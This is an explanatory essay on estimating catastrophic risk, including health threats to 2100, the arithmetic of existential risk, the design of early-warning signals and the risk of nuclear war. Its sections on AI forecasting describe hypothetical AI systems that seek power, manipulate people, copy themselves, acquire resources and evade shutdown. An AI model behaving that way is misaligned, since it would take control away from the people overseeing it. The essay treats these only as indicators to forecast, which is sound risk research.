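The estimate for climate change is probably too low. It compares warming of about 1.8°C with 4.4°C, mainly through effects such as extreme heat and air pollution. Infobae reports that the Commission could not fully quantify drought, lost harvests or displacement, through which climate change might do the most harm.

Adding the estimates would count some losses twice, since one person's early death can result from poverty, poor schooling and obesity at once. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, notes that the Commission forecasts a global burden of disease and injury of 246 billion DALYs to 2100. Dividing the avoidable loss from obesity by this total does not give obesity's share of the burden, because the total describes one expected future, while the avoidable loss comes from comparing two alternative futures.

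Neglectedness also affects the list, but only by helping to decide which risks are included. The Commission left out ischaemic heart disease and several cancers because they already receive substantial attention and money. It nevertheless included high blood pressure and smoking, which cause much heart disease. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely and too hard to influence. It also left out "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, because nobody has made any and Dockrill says the Commission thought it too early to quantify the danger.

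The Commission says that its figures are not a ranking, and CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes an editorial in *The Lancet* that describes the aim as spurring action. Even so, the launch event's subtitle called the work a framework for "prioritizing action", and readers will naturally compare the numbers. The gap between the best and worst futures combines the scale of a threat with how far its course could change, but it doesn't include the cost of moving from one to the other. Reducing obesity might avert 23 billion DALYs, but without that cost, readers can't tell whether the next million dollars would do more good there or in preventing nuclear war.

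The gap also differs from Ord's measure of a risk factor, which compares the factor's present level with its minimum and so counts only what people could gain by improving on the present. The Commission's worst future may be much worse than the one current trends would bring, so a large estimate can include harm that people would avoid by carrying on as they are.

### How much extinction outweighs other losses

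DALYs count the years people lose to early death or poor health, but not the lives of people who are never born. On the Commission's scale, extinction therefore counts only as a very large number of deaths. Many writers on existential risk think this leaves out most of what is at stake.

Bostrom uses a deliberately cautious estimate of how many people have yet to live. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10^16 of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, tiny reductions in existential risk are worth more than almost anything else people could do. Ord gives reducing existential risk a similar priority, adding that extinction would betray the past generations who built what we have inherited.

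The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present ones. He objects to the arithmetic. If every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Eliminating the risk for this century alone raises that to v/r. The gain is exactly v, the value of one century, however high or low the risk is, because the world faces the same risk again in the next century.

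The table applies the formula to two constant risks and to a case in which the danger falls sharply after this century.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected number of centuries survived | Gain from eliminating this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 1 century |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 century |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,333 | 1,667 centuries |

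None of these cases comes anywhere near a billion years, or ten million centuries. Anyone who accepts both the astronomical numbers and the urgency has to believe that the risk is high now but will later stay low for an extremely long time. Thorstad calls the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period the "time of perils" hypothesis. Ord accepts it. He thinks our power to destroy ourselves has outgrown our wisdom, and that a civilisation that survives can learn to keep the risk low permanently. Others hope that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from any single disaster.

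Thorstad finds the evidence for such a fall in risk weak. Settlements that could survive without the Earth are probably a long way off, and distance might not protect them from a hostile AI. New technologies may also keep creating dangers faster than institutions adapt to them. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he adds that estimates of the future's value often assume the population will fill the space available, although demographers now expect it to shrink. The Commission itself forecasts a decline after 2064.

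Under Thorstad's argument, existential risk is still important because one century of human life is worth a great deal. The argument also depends on how long a reduction in risk lasts. A treaty or institution that lowered the danger in every later century would gain much more than one century, so on his model lasting protection deserves priority over temporary protection. His disagreement with Ord is therefore partly about history and politics, and a formula can't settle it.

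*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2023) argues that governments can decide this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for road safety and pollution rules. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about that size.

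Shulman and Thornley think that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion could reduce existential risk over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. For about 330 million Americans, that would prevent 330,000 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $3.3 trillion. The benefit would still exceed the cost if discounting and a more cautious value for each life cut it to a fifth, and this estimate counts only Americans alive today.

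Governments that leave out foreigners can miss much of the harm from global hazards. The Commission estimates that nearly a third of the avoidable health loss from nuclear conflict, 2.97 of 9.35 billion DALYs, would fall on sub-Saharan Africa, where no country has nuclear weapons, according to the beppegrillo.it article. Common Dreams reports that the Commission also says governments acting only for their own populations cannot solve problems of this kind.

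The cost-benefit case is weakest in its assumption that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. No record shows that it would, and if the reduction were only a hundredth of a point, the costs would exceed the benefits. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust estimates of the risk from AI, could therefore accept the method and still reject the result. But measures to prevent catastrophes that kill a tenth of the population, rather than everyone, can also pass the cost-benefit test, and researchers have somewhat better evidence about some of those catastrophes.

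Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for preferring this approach. If the long future counts for as much as Bostrom's numbers imply, a government should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on its present citizens to reduce the risk slightly, and voters would not accept that. They expect that policies which pass the ordinary test would still achieve most of the reduction. The two approaches differ most clearly in how they value projects such as refuges, where a few thousand people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else. A refuge saves almost none of the people alive today, so it is worth little under the ordinary test, but it could save the whole future. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could still pay for some refuges, up to the modest amount that citizens would be willing to spend for later generations.

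## What makes a signal a good early warning?

A probability for a whole century can help a government divide its budget, but it doesn't show whether the danger is greater this year than last. To track that, people have to watch for signs they chose beforehand, because after a disaster almost anything that preceded it can look like a warning.

### Finding canaries on a map

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for choosing warning signs in advance. The method is designed for AI but could be used for other technologies. It begins with an event that someone wants to be warned about.

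Experts start by listing milestones that would probably come before the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into how to build a machine as capable as a person, but knows where today's methods fail. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines still lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone, so if current systems can't learn continually, continual learning goes on the list.

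Next, the experts draw a causal map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can each draw a map and then merge them, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they look for milestones on which many later ones depend, and these are the canaries. A canary may have many arrows leading out of it, so reaching it opens up several lines of progress. It may also be a bottleneck that every route to some important later milestone must pass through.

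Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that paid work requires. They took their milestones from interviews in which 25 experts, including computer scientists and neuroscientists, described what was holding machine learning back. They drew the arrows themselves. For example, they supposed that a system must handle abstract concepts before it can reason about things it cannot observe, and must be able to do that before it can reason about cause and effect.

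The first of three candidate canaries was a system's ability to break an input into separate parts that it can recombine, which was thought to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned earlier. The third was the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

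This map only demonstrates the method, since two people drew it and a few extra arrows could have produced different canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that any such map will be uncertain. They suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they would rather waste some effort on false ones than miss a real one. They also warn that a good map of the route to a powerful technology could help people develop it faster.

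### Five tests of an indicator

A good indicator has to be measurable, meaning that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on whether it has appeared. The three candidates are hard to use as they stand because, for example, nobody could name the day AI acquired flexible memory.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turns experts' loosely worded worries about AI into questions with definite answers. For example, the worry that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have crossed any of several thresholds. Two of these are freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, and preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The writers checked each draft question for harmless events that would count and dangerous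 ones that would not. The drawback of this precision is that a system that kept 4% of citizens from voting would not meet the voting threshold, but people would argue about the answer to a vaguer question just when they needed it.

An indicator's lead time, the time between the warning and the event, must also be longer than the time a response takes. Twenty minutes' warning of a tsunami is enough for a town that can evacuate in fifteen, but not for one that needs an hour. However, earlier signs tend to be less reliable. Old wiring may be visible decades before a house fire, a warm socket days before and smoke only minutes before, but most houses with old wiring never burn down. A sensible owner books an inspection for old wiring, calls an electrician about a warm socket and leaves the house if there is smoke.

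An indicator should be hard to game, because people who would suffer from an alarm have a reason to prevent it. Another question from McCaslin and colleagues is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by acquiring resources or manipulating people. Forecasters found this question informative, but it would make a poor alarm. A developer could avoid triggering it by leaving the system running, and the most reckless developers would be most likely to do so.

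Finally, a good warning sign should be much more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of seeing the sign if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing the sign if the danger is not real. A sign that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and provides no information about whether the danger is real, however frightening it looks.

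### Causes, precursors and correlates

Old wiring is a cause of house fires, and a warm socket is a precursor, an early stage of the process that ends in a fire. If the same electrician also wired the house next door, a fire there last month is a correlate. It makes a fire in this house more probable because the two houses may share a fault, but it doesn't cause one.

Correlates, precursors and causes can all serve as warnings, but they fail in different circumstances. A correlate stops working when its link to the disaster breaks. For example, a fire in a neighbour's house with the same wiring means little if this house has since been rewired. A precursor gives no warning of a disaster that develops in another way. A cause may be present for decades without any disaster, so it is more useful as a target for prevention than as an alarm.

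Cremer and Whittlestone look for precursors, since the arrows in their diagrams show what makes later progress possible. McCaslin and colleagues accept any sign that would change a forecaster's mind, whether or not it is a cause. This brings in more signs but makes the results easier to misread. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of a new law on AI. The law might reduce the risk, but a forecaster could reasonably become more worried when it passed, because governments may have acted only after AI had become alarming. Someone who took the forecast as a judgment of the law would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thought it harmful.

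### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a sign with a high likelihood ratio can leave the probability of a rare disaster low. Suppose a disaster has a yearly risk of 0.1%. A warning signal sounds in 80% of the years in which the disaster is coming and in 5% of the years in which it is not. Over 100,000 such years, the expected results would be:

| | Signal sounds | Signal stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
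| Disaster | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disaster | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

The signal sounds in a total of 5,075 years, and a disaster follows in 80 of them. When it sounds, the probability of disaster is 80 ÷ 5,075, or about 1.6%. It sounds about once every 20 years, and about 62 of every 63 alarms are false. When it doesn't sound, the probability of disaster falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

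The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 5%, or 16. The odds before the signal are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are 16 to 999, which is again a probability of about 1.6%.

For a rare disaster, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few real cases. If the signal caught every disaster but still gave a false alarm in 5% of years without one, an alarm would raise the probability of disaster only to 2%. If it caught 80% of disasters but gave false alarms in only 1% of those years, an alarm would raise the probability to 7.4%. For an alarm from this second signal to raise the probability to 50%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,250 years.

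A probability of 1.6% can still justify action. For example, a precaution that would halve the risk of a disaster causing $10 trillion of damage is worth up to $5 billion in an ordinary year but about $79 billion after an alarm. This supports Cremer and Whittlestone's preference for false alarms over missed warnings, as long as the response is cheap compared with the disaster, but it doesn't support a drastic response to a single alarm.

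In practice, nobody knows these rates precisely. Fifty years without a disaster would contain two or three false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. But people can't observe how often the signal gives warning of a kind of disaster that has never happened. They have to estimate that rate from smaller events, models or judgement, which have the same weaknesses here as they do in estimating the risk itself.

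### What a second signal adds

A second signal of the same quality can make a warning much more reliable if it is independent of the first. When both signals sound, the odds of disaster are multiplied by 16 twice, from 1 to 999 up to 256 to 999, which is a probability of about 20%. A third independent signal would raise the probability to about 80%. However, requiring all three signals would miss more disasters, since they would sound together in only about half of the real cases.

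Independence here means that one signal's errors don't make the other's more likely. If both signals rely on the same satellite or news reports, for example, the second might give a false alarm half the times the first one does. If the second still catches 80% of real cases, it multiplies the odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. The two alarms together then raise the probability to 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for the first alone.

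Signals are seldom independent because the people who design them tend to use similar data and theories, and because one change can set off several at once. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if testers find that AI systems seek power, AI can probably also write and deploy other AI without help. Someone who treated these two signs as independent evidence would become too alarmed. A second signal is therefore most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. In a suspected epidemic, testing sewage adds more to a count of hospital patients than a second count would.

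### The value of information

Researchers with a long list of possible signs need to decide which ones deserve attention. One way is to estimate how much someone would change their mind, on average, after learning whether a sign had appeared. Forecasters call this the value of information.

Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5%. They think a certain sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and that if it does, the risk will be 15%. The risk if the sign doesn't appear follows from these numbers, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 5%:

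(5% − 20% × 15%) ÷ 80% = 2.5%

So the estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5 points, which makes the expected size of the change 4 points. If the sign had only a 1% chance of appearing, seeing it would still raise the estimate to 15%, but the expected change would be just 0.2 points. A sign can therefore have little value because it would hardly change the estimate or because it will almost certainly not appear. A milestone with many arrows on Cremer and Whittlestone's map can also have little value if everyone already expects AI to reach it soon.

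The Forecasting Research Institute's studies use a logarithmic measure of the change, which gives more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than a simple difference would. They compare each question's score with that of a perfect oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The sign in the example would remove about 10% of the person's uncertainty on this scale.

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than popular forecasting sites do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewer arranged these events in a conditional tree, a diagram that branches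 on whether each event happens and shows a revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all of them, then spent longer on a shortlist and on ten of the most popular AI questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant.

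The popular questions were easy to beat, because the people who wrote them were mostly not trying to predict extinction. Even the best question from the interviews, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, while the best popular question removed 0.28%.

All eight raters were superforecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely. A single enthusiastic rater could lift a question to the top, and every question had at least one rater who expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. McCaslin and colleagues asked people who knew the more worried experts well to guess which questions those experts would find informative, and they guessed poorly. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own was in the study only because it was picked at random from the low-ranked half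 of the list, yet the experts rated it second among the questions due by 2030.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

If good near-term indicators existed, people who disagree about AI should be able to name signs that would bring their views together. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 by having eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, work with eleven experts who were worried about AI to find what divided them. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

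Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31. They read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, but three attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said. Limited movement is common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted.

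The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might divide the two sides, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows some of the most decisive questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | AI risk if it happens | AI risk if not | Uncertainty removed |
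|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
| The same finding | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
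| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

For each group, the most decisive question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, since trusted colleagues who changed their minds would presumably have learned something important. But it makes a poor early warning, because those colleagues would change their minds only after seeing some other sign, and it would be better to watch for that sign directly.

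The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude that the most advanced systems can survive and spread on their own. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

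Six of the questions had no value to the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Another concerned published demonstrations that AI systems pursue power or self-preservation as a step towards other goals. Both groups thought this tendency was important, but the question failed partly because of its wording. One participant objected that the forecast depended almost entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration.

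The answers would settle so little partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. If little has happened by 2030, that would match what most sceptics expect, but the concerned group could still be proved right in the decades that follow.

Arithmetic also limits how much a confident sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%. A rare event could still change the estimate a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". One is a pair of incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030, but would respond by raising their estimate of the risk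 of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%.

The concerned group gave inconsistent answers on whether those incidents should raise or lower their risk estimate. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, their median estimate was 37% if the incidents happened and 23% if not. In forecasts that took about an hour, it was 17% if they happened and 23% if not. The wording may have differed between the two versions, but the effect of such disasters is also ambiguous, because they would show that AI was dangerous and might also frighten governments into controlling it.

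People who choose canaries for any hazard face the same difficulties. If they choose signs only by how much they expect them to change minds, they would leave out red flags, even though most would take little effort to watch for. They also need both camps to help draw up the list, because one camp alone would leave out the signs that would persuade the other. And because people interpret the same event differently, they need to write down beforehand what they would conclude from it, as these 22 participants did, so that neither side can explain it away.

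An early warning signal can be useful even if it doesn't end the disagreement. If a government decided that a 0.5% risk was enough to require stricter safeguards, the finding about self-copying AI would raise the median sceptic's estimate from well below that level to well above it. The two groups would still be more than 20 percentage points apart. One of the sceptics said they would consider even a 1% risk high.

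## What raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war, and what warns of it?

The only nuclear attacks in history are the two that the United States made on Japan in August 1945. The 81 years since then without another limit how high the yearly risk can plausibly have been. If it had been 3.6% throughout, the chance of so long a gap would be only 5%. At 1% the chance would be 44%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Yet a yearly risk of 1% from now on would make another attack by 2100 slightly more likely than not, while 0.1% would make it about 7% likely.

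### Three close calls

Researchers study the occasions when a nuclear attack nearly happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, but a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The surviving accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing it.

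On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five missiles were heading from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

The third incident occurred on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from a US submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. The rocket was a scientific one, launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cites the incident as evidence that the danger of war by mistake continued after the Cold War.

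Some people attribute these close calls' outcomes to luck, because a more obedient officer in Petrov's place might have reported the warning as real. Others think the safeguards worked, because Petrov's superiors would have looked for confirmation from radar, and Yeltsin had no reason to expect an attack in 1995. Both readings fit the facts, since every close call ended without nuclear war.

Much depends on which is right. Suppose there have been eight serious close calls in 80 years, and that they continue at that rate of one a decade.

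| Chance that a close call leads to nuclear war | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 | Chance of surviving the first eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 52% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 7% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 99% |

The risk by 2100 varies about seventyfold across the table's rows, yet on every row people would quite probably have survived the first eight close calls. Finding more close calls in the archives wouldn't necessarily raise the estimate. If there had been 80 instead of eight, they would have happened ten times as often, but 80 peaceful endings would also show that each one was less likely to lead to war.

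### A fault tree for war by mistake

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for a war that starts when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In their model, false alarms occur at random around an average rate (a Poisson process), and each must pass several checks before it can lead to a launch. In the United States, duty officers review the sensor data first, senior commanders join if the officers can't dismiss the alarm, and the president joins last. They assume that Russia's procedures are similar.

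The model combines the chance of a US–Russian crisis, the rate of false alarms and the probability that leaders would launch in response to one. Crises matter because leaders who already fear an attack are more likely to believe an alarm. For illustration, suppose one false alarm a decade reaches a country's leaders, who would launch in response to one in 1,000 in calm times but one in ten during a crisis. If crises take up 2% of the time, the yearly risk is about 0.01% from calm periods and 0.02% from crises, so crises account for about two-thirds of the total.

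Real values for these inputs are hard to find. In their supplement, Barrett and colleagues note that governments have published little about false alarms, and the US counts they cite cover only 1977 to 1983. No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so there are no data on how often that happens. RAND also found that the US government did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

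Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two safeguards. Each country could keep its missile submarines farther from the other's coast, which would give leaders more time to decide whether an alarm was real. Or both could lower their alert levels part of the time, which would make them less inclined to believe an alarm. Both measures reduced the modelled risk. But the institute cautions against adopting them before checking their effect on other risks, including deliberate war. For example, a country that needs hours to prepare its missiles might tempt an enemy to strike first.

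### The 2024 survey of experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, the first about causes and the second about policies.

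The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A quarter of the experts said 1% or below, and another quarter said 18.5% or above. The median among 401 members of the US public was 10%. Participants with high estimates mentioned wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates mentioned the decades without nuclear use, better safety mechanisms and leaders' interest in staying alive. Some also doubted that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people unless it destroyed major cities.

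Experts have given higher estimates of the risk in the past. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but a single outcome is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

Participants also said how their estimates would change if they learned that certain events would happen by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Effect on risk (experts) | Effect on risk (superforecasters) |
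|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 0.5% | × 4 | × 6.7 |
| Nuclear attack in response to a false alarm | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3 | × 3 |
| 500 deaths in US–Russian fighting | 5% | 1.8% | × 3.1 | × 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | × 2.3 | × 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| 500 deaths in Indian–Pakistani fighting | 20% | 6.5% | × 1.4 | No change |

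A deliberate attack would change the experts' estimates the most, but they thought it very unlikely. Based on their median answers, learning whether Taiwan will be invaded would move a 5% estimate of the risk of nuclear war by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 points for learning whether there will be a deliberate attack. These figures are rough because only 36 experts answered the question about Taiwan's effect on the risk.

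The two groups differ most on war by mistake. The experts thought an attack prompted by a false alarm slightly more likely than a deliberate one, while the superforecasters thought it only a fifth as likely. An earlier group of forecasters, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, was closer to the experts and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to escalation. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%.

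For the policy questions, Williams and colleagues asked participants to consider only a policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would indicate about relations between governments.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
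| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint AI risk assessment and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Treaty ending production of bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% |
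| All six | 50% | 42% | – |

Sceptics of the communications network replied that some states have ignored their existing hotlines. Sceptics of failsafe reviews thought accidents contribute little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards restraint, although some experts think stronger arsenals prevent war by improving deterrence. The survey also had very few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia.

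### From war to famine

A war that killed 10 million people would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Whether a larger nuclear war could kill billions depends mainly on smoke. Burning cities produce soot, and soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can block sunlight for years. In the resulting nuclear winter, temperatures drop, harvests fail and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

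In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. They estimated that a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. Both estimates assume that international food trade stops.

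The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Alan Robock and other proponents of the nuclear winter hypothesis objected that the simulated district contained too little to burn and that the simulation ended too early. The Los Alamos team stood by its result.

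Real fires give each side some support. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, and the global cooling that some scientists had feared did not follow. But in 2017 smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and made it rise higher. No modern city has burned in a nuclear war, so nobody knows which precedent fits better. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large gaps in knowledge about several steps between explosion and famine, including how much material would burn.

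Famine leading to extinction is less likely still. Even on Xia's figures, about three billion people would survive, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves fairly well. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament likewise gave nuclear extinction only about a fiftieth of the probability they gave nuclear catastrophe. Someone who rejects nuclear winter altogether should lower their probability of billions of deaths much more than their probability of war.

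### Six signals and their present readings

The table shows a signal for each of six factors, with its reading in late November 2026. The lead times are approximate.

| Factor | Signal | Reading | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Binding limits and inspections | None between the United States and Russia | Years |
| Arsenals | Number of warheads | China's has tripled since 2020 | Years |
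| Launch on warning | Serious false alarms per year | Secret | Minutes |
| Testing | Nuclear explosions | No confirmed test since 2017 | Months to years |
| Crises | Fighting that involves nuclear-armed states | Wars in Ukraine and Iran | Hours to weeks |
| AI in command systems | Verified limits on its use | None | Unknown |

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped six years earlier because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps, the newspaper reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The end of inspections would have given years of warning,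 though at first it looked like a side effect of the pandemic.

Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The day after the limits expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible. Six months later, a source told Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that there was no dialogue. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and pledged to discuss nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no treaty talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

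A summit between adversaries is little reason to lower an estimate of the risk, because the median participant in the 2024 survey thought such summits would make no difference. A treaty would be a better reason. Among the 25 experts who considered a successor to New START, the median estimate was that it would cut the risk by 20%. The first US–Russian inspection since 2020 would be an even clearer sign of lower risk, because governments can sign a declaration without changing anything.

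China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and has more than 600 now. The Pentagon projects 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). Growth at this pace leaves years for negotiation. It is an ambiguous warning of war because a larger arsenal may make an enemy more cautious, but it clearly increases the number of cities a war could destroy.

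The United States and Russia can both launch land-based missiles on warning, before incoming warheads arrive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between them, and less from a nearby submarine, so leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to launch. Current false-alarm rates would show how often this system comes under strain, but governments keep them secret, so outsiders can only watch for changes in declared policy.

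Nuclear tests are much easier to observe. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a monitoring network, and more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are operating, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. But the treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. North Korea conducted the last confirmed test in 2017.

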